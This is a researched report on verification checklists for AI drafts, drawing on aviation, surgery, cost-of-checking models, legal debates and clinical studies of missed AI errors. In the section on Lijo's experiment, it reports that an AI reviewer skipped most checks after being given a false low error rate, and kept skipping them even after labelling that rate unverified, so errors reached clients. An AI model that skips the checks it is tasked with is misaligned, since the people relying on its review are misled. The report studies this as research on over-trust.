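# Verification checklists for reviewing AI-generated outputs

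## What a verification checklist is and why AI drafts are hard to check

A verification checklist is a fixed list of checks that a person completes before accepting a piece of work. Airline pilots complete one before takeoff, and surgical teams before the first incision. In this report, the work is a draft produced by an AI system, such as a summary of a patient's record, a legal memo, a suggested diagnosis or a financial analysis. The professional responsible for the draft can read it and correct whatever looks wrong, which is free review, or work through a checklist written beforehand. Each line of the checklist is an item, which the professional answers with, for example, a tick, a number or a name.

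Lists like this are easy to write, but it is harder to say whether they help. A reviewer with a list may check more of the draft than a reviewer without one and still catch no more of its errors, because they can look at a passage without noticing what is wrong with it. Much may also depend on the items, since a reviewer can hardly answer some of them without opening the source but can tick others in a second.

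### Memory, attention and the record

A checklist has three uses, the most familiar of which is prompting memory. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airlines, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), describes the checklist as a memory aid that helps crews avoid overlooking critical items. This use assumes that the pilot knows how to do each item but might forget to do it.

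A list also directs attention. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a NASA study that observed 42 airline crews over 72 flights, sets out eight objectives for a cockpit checklist. The first is recall, and others include a convenient order for moving hands and eyes along the panels and a way for crew members to check one another. The last is quality control over the pilots by management and regulators, which points to a list's remaining job of leaving a record that somebody else can inspect.

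A checklist can still leave a record when it has failed at its other two jobs. Tick-box completion means marking an item as done without making the check it names. This can also happen aloud. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design And Crew Performance* (1995) describes pilots who, in a busy phase of flight, give the proper response first and look at the control afterwards. A skipped item, a check that the reviewer leaves out, at least shows up as a gap if the reviewer fills in the form honestly. An attestation, a signed statement that someone has checked the work, provides a record and does very little else.

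Checklist designers can try to ensure that reviewers do the checks they record by using evidence-demanding items. A reviewer can answer these only with something found by checking, such as a value, a page number or a quoted line. For example, a reviewer can tick "Doses checked" without opening the medication chart, but needs the chart to fill in "Dose in the medication chart, and page".

### From the Model 299 to the operating room

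The usual story of the checklist's origin begins at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. Boeing's Model 299, the four-engined prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off on a test flight, pitched up, stalled at about 300 feet, crashed and burned. The Army pilot, Major Ployer Hill, was flying the model for the first time. He died, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died later.

*Model 299 Crash* (1935), from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, reports that the investigating board ruled out structural failure and engine trouble and blamed a locked elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The lock held the elevator slightly upward. The pilot would have noticed little during the ground run. Once the aircraft was flying, the force on the elevator grew with the square of the airspeed and kept lifting the nose until the wings stalled. The board thought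 a pilot was unlikely to discover the lock before it was too late.

The board left three possibilities open: nobody tried to unlock the controls, the pilot pressed the locking handle only part of the way, or the handle went all the way down and the mechanism failed to disengage. The board found no evidence that the mechanism had ever malfunctioned, but would not rule out a malfunction. Popular retellings say that the pilot forgot to release the lock, which is more definite than the board's finding. A first-person account in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, apparently by the co-pilot, Donald Putt, states that neither Putt nor Hill had unlocked the controls. According to the same account, this was easy to miss because the new bomber's locks were internal, whereas earlier aircraft had used a piece of wood with a red streamer.

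Air Corps personnel responded to the crash by writing checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing, according to Air Force Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013). The idea already existed in 1911, when Benjamin Foulois, an Army flier, drafted regulations requiring the pilot and mechanic to inspect the aircraft independently before every flight and report their results. A British squadron's notes on the Bristol Fighter, from March 1918, instructed pilots to confirm that the engine temperature was between 65 and 85 degrees. The crash made written checklists an established practice. Catchpole (2015), writing about checklists in medicine, cautions that people who draw analogies to aviation tend to credit the checklist with preventing accidents and leave out the design changes that were also necessary.

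Surgery adopted the checklist about seventy years later. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The checklist draws on lessons from aviation, according to its developers' abstract on the Stanford Health Care website, which also notes that the two fields differ. The checklist's nineteen items are divided among three pauses in an operation. The first edition of WHO's *Implementation Manual* calls these pauses Sign In, Time Out and Sign Out, while the revised manual, WHO (2009), uses headings based on their timing.

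Before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure, the site and consent. It also checks that the surgeon has marked the site, the anaesthesia equipment and drugs are in order, and the pulse oximeter works, and it reviews allergies, airway problems and the risk of heavy blood loss. Before the incision, everyone gives their name and role and agrees aloud on the patient, the operation and the incision site. They confirm that the patient received antibiotics within the last 60 minutes and that the necessary scans are on display, then discuss what might go wrong. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the name of the procedure and the counts of instruments, sponges and needles, reads the specimen labels aloud, and raises any equipment problems. The team then discusses its concerns about the patient's recovery.

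One person, often a nurse, coordinates all this. According to the manual, that person can and should keep the team from moving on until it has dealt with each step. Some items, such as "Is the site marked?", resemble cockpit checks because anyone in the room can see the answer. Others, such as "What are the critical or non-routine steps?", start a discussion and have no correct response that could be written in advance.

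### Reading then doing, doing then confirming

A flight crew can read each checklist item and do it before moving to the next, as a cook follows a recipe, or do the work from memory and then use the list to confirm that it is right. Aviation has several names for each method. Degani and Wiener call the first a "do-list", and the Flight Safety Foundation contrasts it with a "verification list".

In the challenge-and-response method, one pilot calls out a checklist item (the challenge), and the other verifies the control or instrument and announces its state (the response). At some airlines, the first pilot verifies it too. Degani and Wiener use the term only for lists that crews run after the work, and they attribute the method's strength to two kinds of redundancy. First, a pilot attends to each setting when making it, and the crew attends to it again when reading the list. Second, two people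 look at it. A do-list lacks the first kind of redundancy, so a mistake can go unnoticed after an interruption breaks the sequence.

For routine procedures, airline crews mostly act first and confirm afterwards. The FAA describes a "flow", a sequence of actions done from memory, followed by a shorter checklist of the most critical items in it. But according to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), an industry briefing, FAA inspectors should not accept this do-then-verify method for emergency procedures unless the operator has substantial evidence that it works there. This is probably because crews almost never perform those procedures, so their memory of them is unreliable.

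Reviewing an AI draft is a form of doing-then-confirming in which the software does the work and a person confirms it. A pilot who answers "flaps, fifteen" may well have moved the lever a minute earlier, but the reviewer of a draft may never have opened the documents behind it. Unless the reviewer goes to those documents, they are only reading the text for the first time, not rechecking the evidence. Someone reviewing alone also has nobody to notice a careless response.

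People have long disagreed about how long a checklist should be. Degani and Wiener found that one airline's checklist for the Boeing 757 had 50 items between engine start and takeoff, while another's had 13 for the same aircraft. Supporters of long checklists want everything verified, while opponents expect pilots to run a long list badly or not at all. Degani and Wiener remark that legal departments would always include the doubtful items. One airline's checklist for a short-haul jet had 81 items up to takeoff, and its pilots worried about poor discipline, since short-haul crews may run their checklists as many as ten times a day. Checklist fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs as checklists multiply, lengthen or become routine.

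Part of the gap between 50 and 13 arose because some airlines had pilots check items that the 757 could check itself. The plane can detect some wrong settings and alert the crew. The Airbus A320 went further by showing the critical items and the state of each on its screens before takeoff and landing, and clearing them as the crew completed them. An office equivalent is the pre-filled checklist, in which software supplies the answers and a person only confirms them.

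### What changes when the work is an AI draft

To check the item "Flaps set," a pilot looks at a lever within reach and a gauge in plain view. The crew already knows the correct setting, and only a few are possible. The check can still fail, and the FAA warns that crew members sometimes see what they expect to see. But a pilot who does look can tell whether the flaps are set correctly.

The claims in an AI draft usually can't be checked from the draft alone. The reviewer has to look up the correct information in a source such as a medical record, court judgment or spreadsheet, or work it out. Whoever writes the checklist cannot know which claims the next draft will contain, so the items have to be general, such as "citations are accurate" or "figures match the source". One item may require forty separate checks in one draft and three in another, but the reviewer records both with the same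 single tick.

Cockpit checklists stay short partly by using what the FAA calls representative items, single checks that confirm many steps. If all the engine indications are in the green, for example, the whole start sequence must have gone right. Text from a language model offers no dependable equivalent. Nine accurate citations are some evidence of how often the system gets citations right, but the tenth may still be wrong. A wrong sentence may well read as smoothly as the ones around it.

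Reviewers also need to search for different kinds of errors in different ways. In a hypothetical example, an AI summarizes a patient's hospital stay from the hospital's own notes.

- Fabrication is content that the sources do not support, often called hallucination. The summary lists an allergy to penicillin, and there is no such allergy anywhere in the notes.
- A wrong detail is a real item with a false value. The patient takes 25 milligrams of a heart drug, and the summary has 50.
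- With a misread source, the passage exists but means something else. A specialist wrote "consider stopping warfarin if bleeding recurs", which becomes "warfarin stopped" in the summary.
- In a faulty inference the facts are right and the conclusion does not follow. The summary reports that the kidneys are recovering because creatinine, a waste product in the blood, fell by half in two days. It did fall by half. The patient was on dialysis, which removes creatinine whether or not the kidneys recover.
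- Omission is the absence of something that should be there. The radiologist asked for a repeat scan of a spot on the lung in three months, and the summary has no mention of it.

The categories overlap. A dose of 50 milligrams also has no support in the notes, and one researcher might count it as fabrication while another might not. Two studies may therefore report different rates partly because they classify errors differently.

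The wrong dose is the easiest of these to catch, since the reviewer knows which page to open and what to compare. The invented allergy is harder, because the reviewer has to confirm that it appears nowhere in the notes. Looking things up won't expose the kidney error, so the reviewer has to know what dialysis does. A reviewer who checks every line of the draft against the notes will still miss the missing scan, because no line mentions it. To find it, the reviewer has to check the notes against the draft, or use a checklist item that names what to look for, such as "follow-up the radiologist requested". Checklists have long been used to prompt memory, and that use carries over most directly to omissions like this one.

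### Counting what a reviewer catches

To measure how well a reviewer finds errors, researchers need to know how many errors the output contains. They often use planted errors, which are mistakes they add on purpose. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. A false alarm is correct content that the reviewer marks as wrong.

Suppose a draft contains 100 statements, of which 10 are wrong, and leave omissions aside. Four imaginary reviewers might do as follows.

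| Reviewer | Errors found (of 10) | Detection rate | Correct statements marked wrong (of 90) | False-alarm rate | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, skims | 3 | 30% | 1 | 1% | 92 |
| B, checks sources | 8 | 80% | 3 | 3% | 95 |
| C, doubts everything | 9 | 90% | 27 | 30% | 72 |
| D, accepts everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 90 |

Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, reveals little about how well someone reviews. D reviewed nothing and still got 90 of 100 verdicts right, well ahead of C, who found nearly every error. Accepting everything scores even higher when the AI makes fewer errors; with one wrong statement in a hundred, it would score 99. The detection rate alone is not enough either, because it leaves out false alarms. C found one more error than B but raised 24 more false alarms. Each false alarm takes time to resolve, and if C "corrects" the statement without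 resolving it, C adds an error that the AI never made.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. A low detection rate does not prove it, since A may have been short of time, or may not have known the subject. The sign to look for is that the same person would have done better without the machine's answer in front of them. If A, working from the notes alone, would have got eight of those ten statements right, then at least five of the seven misses come from having seen the draft. (A human colleague's draft might have had some of the same pull. That would take another comparison.)

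In experiments, people have followed wrong AI suggestions where they would have chosen better alone. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reviews earlier studies of this pattern and calls it overreliance. Showing people the AI's reasons did not appear to solve the problem, and in some studies may have made it worse. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely weigh each recommendation and its explanation. Instead, they suggest, people form a general impression of the system's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation adds to that impression.

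### Checklists as cognitive forcing functions

If the trouble is that people don't stop to think, one remedy is to make them. Researchers on medical diagnosis already called such a remedy a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgment and gets the person to reason deliberately. Training doctors about bias in a classroom does not count, because it happens beforehand. Buçinca and colleagues give as examples checklists, diagnostic time-outs, and asking the person to rule out an alternative explicitly. They then applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions by building the step into the interface.

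However, none of the three designs they tested was a checklist. In one, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it; in another, they decided first and could revise afterwards; and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and, with help from a simulated AI, replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. All three designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

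The case for treating a checklist as a forcing function in AI review rests on its use in medicine and on an analogy. The analogy seems fair for an item that sends the reviewer to the source, but weaker for a row of boxes, which an experienced reviewer can tick about as automatically as they accept the draft. Choosing one ingredient on a plate is also very different from reading a ten-page memo, where the reviewer first has to work out which sentences are worth checking. On average, the forcing designs helped participants more if they scored high on "need for cognition", a personality measure of how motivated someone is to think hard. If checklists work the same way, they may be least helpful to the reviewers most inclined to accept a draft without checking it.

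## A simple model of what checking catches and when it pays

A checklist catches an error in an AI draft only if one of its items covers that kind of error, the reviewer carries out the check, and the check reveals the error. The chance of a catch is the product of three shares:

coverage × execution × detection

Coverage is the share of errors that at least one checklist item addresses. Execution is the share of covered errors for which the reviewer does the check, and detection is the share of checked errors that the reviewer notices.

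As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose coverage is 80%, execution 70% and detection 60%. Then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.34. Of 100 errors, the list has no item for 20. The reviewer skips or merely ticks the checks for another 24, looks at 22 more without noticing anything wrong, and finds 34. None of the three shares looks alarming, and yet two errors in three get through. (A reviewer may also stumble on an error that no item covers, as any reader might. The product leaves those catches out.)

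### Longer lists and second reviewers

Adding an item for each missed error can lower the catch rate if the longer list makes the reviewer hurry. Suppose new items raise coverage from 80% to 90%. If execution stays at 70%, the catch rate rises from 34% to 38%, but if execution falls to 60%, the catch rate drops to 32%. The new items raise the catch rate only if execution stays above about 62%. They probably cover rarer errors, since whoever wrote the list presumably started with the common ones, but hurrying affects every item. Studies of routine use are needed to find out whether long lists reduce execution this much.

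Another remedy is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each caught 34% of errors and missed errors independently, both would miss 0.66 × 0.66 = 44%, and the pair would catch 56%. But if they use the same checklist, neither has an item for the 20% of errors outside it, so the pair catches 53% even if they are independent in every other way.

Two reviewers of the same output probably don't make errors independently. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a paper on safety systems with two redundant channels, describes an argument by Eckhardt and Lee that seems to apply equally to people. Some cases are harder than others for everyone, so when the first channel fails, the case was probably a hard one and the second channel is more likely to fail too. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace linked errors by nuclear plant operators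 to a mistaken mindset that persists until new information corrects it. They warn that even a change of crew does not guarantee independence. A second reviewer who reads only the same fluent draft may form the same mistaken impression as the first, but opening the source gives the reviewer a chance to correct it.

Nuclear risk analysts estimate this dependence with a 1983 method called THERP. If a second person working independently would fail with probability *k*, THERP's "high dependence" formula gives them a (1 + *k*)/2 chance of failing once the first person has failed. With *k* = 0.66, that chance is 0.83, so 55% of errors get past both reviewers. The pair catches 45%, and the second reviewer adds 11 percentage points instead of the 22 an independent reviewer would add. This halving is only a convention, and Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed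 in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's dependence values never had a documented basis. Their early estimates, for pairs of actions by student operators on a simulator, range from 20% to 100% dependence, where the formula assumes 50%.

### The break-even error rate

Catching more errors takes more time, and at some point the extra time outweighs the harm the errors would do. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst saved more time, but someone will eventually have to deal with the two wrong figures left in the brief. Lijo therefore counts the losses from missed errors as well as the time spent, no matter who bears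 those losses.

Lijo's experiment uses a brief with nine figures. Looking up one figure in the filings takes 3 minutes, and an error that reaches the client takes 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to deal with. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain a wrong figure, assuming at most one per draft.

- A reviewer who checks nothing spends no time and lets every error through, at an expected cost of 600*q* minutes per draft.
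- A reviewer who checks all nine figures spends 9 × 3 = 27 minutes, and nothing escapes.

The two are equal when 600*q* = 27, so *q* = 0.045. If more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, checking everything is better than checking nothing. The break-even rate per figure is 3/600, or one wrong figure in 200.

The calculation assumes that a check never misses an error and that a correction takes no time. A check that takes the same 27 minutes but catches only 60% of errors saves 360*q* minutes, so it is worthwhile only when *q* is above 7.5%. If an escaped error wasted 100 hours, the break-even rate for a check that catches every error would fall to 0.45%.

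Factories have used the same rule for decades. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes the version by the quality expert W. E. Deming, in which a factory inspects every piece if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspects none if the rate is lower. Baudin adds that the cost of accepting a defective piece is hard to assess because most of it is damage to reputation. Papadakis, who reviewed manufacturing examples of Deming's rule, notes that it assumes the process is continuously monitored and that no batches come from periods when it was out of control. This assumption may not hold for an AI tool, because its error rate may change with a software update or a different kind of document.

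### How much checking is enough

Lijo's general model lets the reviewer stop anywhere between checking nothing and checking everything. It assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that a repaired draft is sound, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. It also assumes that after *V* minutes, the chance of having found a defect that is there is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find one, so the reviewer is more likely to find it in an early minute than in a later one. The reviewer chooses the checking time that minimises total expected minutes, including the minutes lost if a defect is missed, given what they believe the error rate to be.

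The first of Lijo's three propositions on checking is that, however good the AI is, a job takes at least as long as specifying the task, waiting for the draft and checking it.

The second gives the best checking time. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding the defect in that minute, multiplied by the time a catch saves, exceeds one minute. A catch saves *c* − *R*, the time lost to an escape minus the time a repair takes. The reviewer should therefore stop once the chance that the draft still contains a defect has fallen to κ/(*c* − *R*). With κ = 5 minutes, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, that is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

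The stopping point is the same however likely the draft was to be defective. A reviewer who knows that 10% of drafts are defective checks for about 12 minutes, and one who knows that 1% are defective checks for less than a minute, but both end with an error rate of 0.85%. In this range, a better AI shortens the review without changing the final error rate. Quality improves only once the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, the point at which checking stops. Faster checking improves quality much sooner, because it lowers κ and therefore the stopping point. An AI draft that gives a page number for every claim would have this effect, if the page numbers are right.

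The third proposition is about over-trust. A reviewer who believes the AI errs less often than it does checks less, finishes sooner and lets more errors through. In the same example, with a true error rate above 8.5%, someone who underestimates the rate tenfold finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Someone who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7 minutes. Lijo's formulas depend on the assumed search curve, but for any curve, over-trust never slows the work or reduces the errors left in it.

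Lijo draws four predictions from all this:

- Checking time falls in proportion to the logarithm of the AI's error rate.
- Among well-informed reviewers who still check, a better AI does not reduce escaped errors.
- Making output easier to verify reduces both escapes and total time.
- Over-trust makes work faster and worse.

Even a reviewer who judges the risk accurately may check too little. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who choose how much to hand to an AI and how hard to check it, based on their own gains and losses instead of their employer's. With Lijo's numbers, a reviewer who personally bears 60 of the 600 minutes has a break-even rate of 27/60, or 45%. If the true error rate is 10%, skipping the check makes sense for the reviewer but loses the firm time on average. Huang and colleagues also prove that a tiny difference in checking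 ability can switch a worker's best choice from verifying to delegating without checking at all. A checklist item that demands evidence might help, since it makes a skipped check visible to the people who bear the loss.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the first and last of the four predictions on AI reviewers. The briefs reported revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, from filings newer than the AI models' training data. Some drafts contained a planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or two transposed digits. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its only tool showed one line of one company's statement at a time, and its prompt included the 3-minute and 10-hour values. Lijo finalized the hypotheses and the analysis after a pilot, before the main run of 540 sessions.

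One part of the experiment capped the number of lookups, with 25 defective drafts at each cap. The table shows the catch rates and the expected cost per draft, calculated from the prices in the prompt.

| Lookups | Planted errors caught | Expected minutes if 2% of drafts are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 32% | 11 | 23 | 44 |
| 3 | 48% | 15 | 25 | 40 |
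| 9 | 100% | 27 | 27 | 27 |

Near the break-even rate, a single lookup is better than checking everything or checking nothing, because the reviewer was good at choosing which line to check. It picked the line with the incorrect figure about twice as often as a random pick would have (32% against 15%). With a random pick, one lookup would come to about 13 minutes at the 2% rate, slightly more than not checking at all.

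When free to choose, the reviewer almost never took this middle course. Given the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. It checked more as the rate rose, as Lijo had predicted. At 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where the costs are nearly equal, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upward it did so in all of them.

Lijo then gave the AI reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, with a prompt that put the rate at 3%. That is below the break-even rate, so by the prompt's figures checking was not worth the time. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and averaged 7.2 fewer per review than when the prompt gave the true rate. Nine of the twelve wrong figures reached the client, affecting 22.5% of all drafts, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. Per draft, the reviewer saved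 21 minutes of checking but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Another version of the prompt also gave 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified but still checked nothing.

In the three-part product, execution fell sharply while detection did not fall. Across the true-rate and false-rate versions, the AI corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked at a line that exposed it, and all 16 escapes came from reviews where it never looked at such a line.

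Several of Lijo's expectations failed. Checking did not rise gradually with the error rate. The whole effect of over-trust came from the reviewer checking less; it was no more accepting of what it did check. The model's small, constant rate of escaped errors never appeared, because the formula is for a search that never runs out, and nine lookups cover all nine figures in a brief. Lijo could not test the reviewer on natural errors, since the drafting AI, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. In 20 of those, the reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting plus review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

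The experiment is weak evidence of how well people check. A person seldom knows the AI's error rate or has a price for an escaped error. People also get tired, and they can look straight at a wrong figure and pass it. The reviewer in the experiment never did that, but it was a single AI model following arithmetic in its prompt, on short briefs with planted errors. The test does show that a false belief about reliability can let errors through by itself, without fatigue or carelessness. Lijo mentions a human parallel in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities were faster than a control group but more often wrong. They may have over-trusted it, or may have had too little at stake to check.

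### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers have a particular reason to care about how much work checking takes, since they answer to the court for everything they file. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that each gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. Net value means the time and money saved minus the time and money spent on verification. In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis and acknowledges that the technology can be useful in some contexts.

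In Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Stephen Embry describes an AI that does research that would take a lawyer 10 hours and returns 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point in question, which Embry thinks could easily take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. If each citation took 24 minutes, the AI would save no time. If each took 5 minutes, the lawyer would finish checking in about two hours and save nearly eight.

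So the paradox depends on a number that is missing from the argument. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, criticizes this lack of timings and adds that lawyers already verify memos from junior colleagues. The second objection is fair, because only checking beyond what a junior colleague's memo would need counts against the AI. One source of extra work, raised by a lawyer in the comments, is invented cases, which can take a long time to rule out because there is nothing to find.

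Under Lijo's ceiling, the paradox holds for someone who checks everything when checking and repair take as long as the work itself, because the AI then saves no time. Checking alone can be faster. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. Lijo calculates that full review limits the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to about 3.6 times. But graders preferred its drafts to the expert's own work only 39% of the time. If the expert redid the other drafts from scratch, the speedup would shrink to 1.12 times, which is close to what Yuvaraj calls "negligible". Most of the lost time would be spent redoing work, and a better model would need fewer of its drafts redone.

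Yuvaraj's stronger claim, that verification grows to match each gain, does not follow from the model. The best checking time depends on the error rate multiplied by the cost of a missed error. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors and people then trust it with work where a missed error costs ten times as much, checking takes about as long as before, and people keep the time they saved on drafting.

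An absolute duty to verify would change this, because every check would then be required however low the error rate. But Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence* that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 ties the amount of verification to the tool and the task, and permits less when prior testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". New York's model court rule is stricter about invented authorities. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who files a document must ensure that it contains no fictitious cases. A lawyer there must confirm that all 25 cases exist, and can save time only on the slower task of reading them.

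Selective checking works only if the reviewer can tell which parts are more likely to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimated how much of the output a reviewer would have to inspect to keep remaining errors within 1% of it, across six kinds of document work in finance. The estimate was 100% when the tools stated no confidence in their answers, and 49% when they cited a source and stated a confidence for each answer. Ahuja set the cutoff for what to check using half the cases and tested it on the rest, where it kept errors within the limit for 17 of 20 tool set-ups.

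These calculations assume a reviewer who catches every error they inspect, and no human reviewers took part. They also average over very different tasks. When the tools summarised real fund documents, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones. Ahuja concludes that AI is worth using even with full review when checking takes much less work than producing the output, as in copying fixed fields out of a document, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

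To use the break-even rate, a firm also needs to know the error rate, which Williams finds nobody has measured for most legal tasks. A firm could measure its own, but showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.5% of drafts are wrong takes about 67 fully checked drafts in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task. The firm might have to repeat this when the tool changes.

The paradox is hardest to avoid when the error is an omission. Williams argues that the only way to find a controlling case missing from a memo is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. Checking then takes as much work as the job itself, unless the reviewer already knows what to look for.

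## Experiments on how many AI errors professionals find unaided

The model's execution and detection shares were invented, but researchers have measured something close to the two multiplied together. They have done this mostly in medicine, by giving doctors AI output with known errors and counting how many they catch unaided. In three such experiments, doctors caught between about a sixth and a third of the errors. A checklist has to improve on that to be worth the time it takes.

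### Junior clinicians and trainees

The lowest figure comes from a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's commentary, reports that junior clinicians in the study's simulated encounters found only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, and 13% of them found no hallucinations at all.

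Ashoo's summary leaves out how many clinicians took part, what the scenarios were, and how often people objected to correct information. It also does not specify whether the researchers planted the hallucinations or used ones that GPT-4o had produced. The low figure could therefore reflect careless readers or very well-hidden errors. The 13% is also less alarming than it sounds, because someone who finds 15.8% of errors and sees only four will find none about half the time.

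The result on stakes is harder to explain away. In Lijo's model, reviewers check for longer when a missed error has worse consequences, so they should catch more errors. These clinicians did not catch more when the stakes were higher, but nobody could be harmed in the simulation, and some of them may have tried harder without finding more.

Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025) tested 137 general practice trainees at four centres in China. The trainees marked GPT-4o's answers and explanations for questions from a mock physician exam as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Half of the answers were wrong. The trainees worked in supervised groups so that they could not look anything up.

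The paper counts accepting a correct answer as a "hit", so its 86% hit rate is easy to misread. In terms of errors found, the median trainee rejected 26% of the wrong answers, and failed to accept 14% of the right ones. That is only slightly better than objecting at random. (Zhou and colleagues dropped five questionnaires with perfect scores, which lowers the results a little.)

The trainees applied a stricter standard to the clinical cases than to the knowledge questions but judged them less accurately. This fits the finding on stakes, since people can become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The paper also links frequent AI use to stricter judgment, but the evidence is weak. Only 18 trainees fell outside the lenient group, and the paper's own table lists 61% of them as non-users of AI, compared with 32% of the lenient group.

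### Practising physicians and messages to patients

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) on 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians let two-thirds of those through, and only one physician fixed all four.

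Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians caught this last error, and at least 13 missed each of the four.

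Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, which makes 28 to 36 unedited replies across the four drafts. Physicians missed the error about 53 times in total. In the other 17 to 25 misses, between a third and a half of the total, the physician had read at least some of the draft and changed something in it, but left the error in place.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Neither account names the model, which must date from 2025 or earlier.

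Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected the published figures on human readers and found little sign that omissions are harder to find than false statements, though one would expect them to be. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* asserts that they are harder to find in AI summaries. The physicians in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors, but this comparison is weak evidence because it covers only four faulty drafts.

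Reported detection rates are higher in tasks where readers are looking for errors. Fox and colleagues cite twelve radiologists who found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, where the gap is visible in the sentence itself. They also cite three clinicians in *CARE* (2026), a study of software that flags errors in summaries, who found 50.4% of the omissions in medical summaries with the source document alongside. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, enough to hit some real omissions by chance, and Fox and colleagues call the figure an optimistic upper bound.

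### What AI training did not prevent

If experience is not enough, training in how AI goes wrong might help doctors. A trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 tested physicians who already had such training. According to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

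Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the answers on the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

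| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

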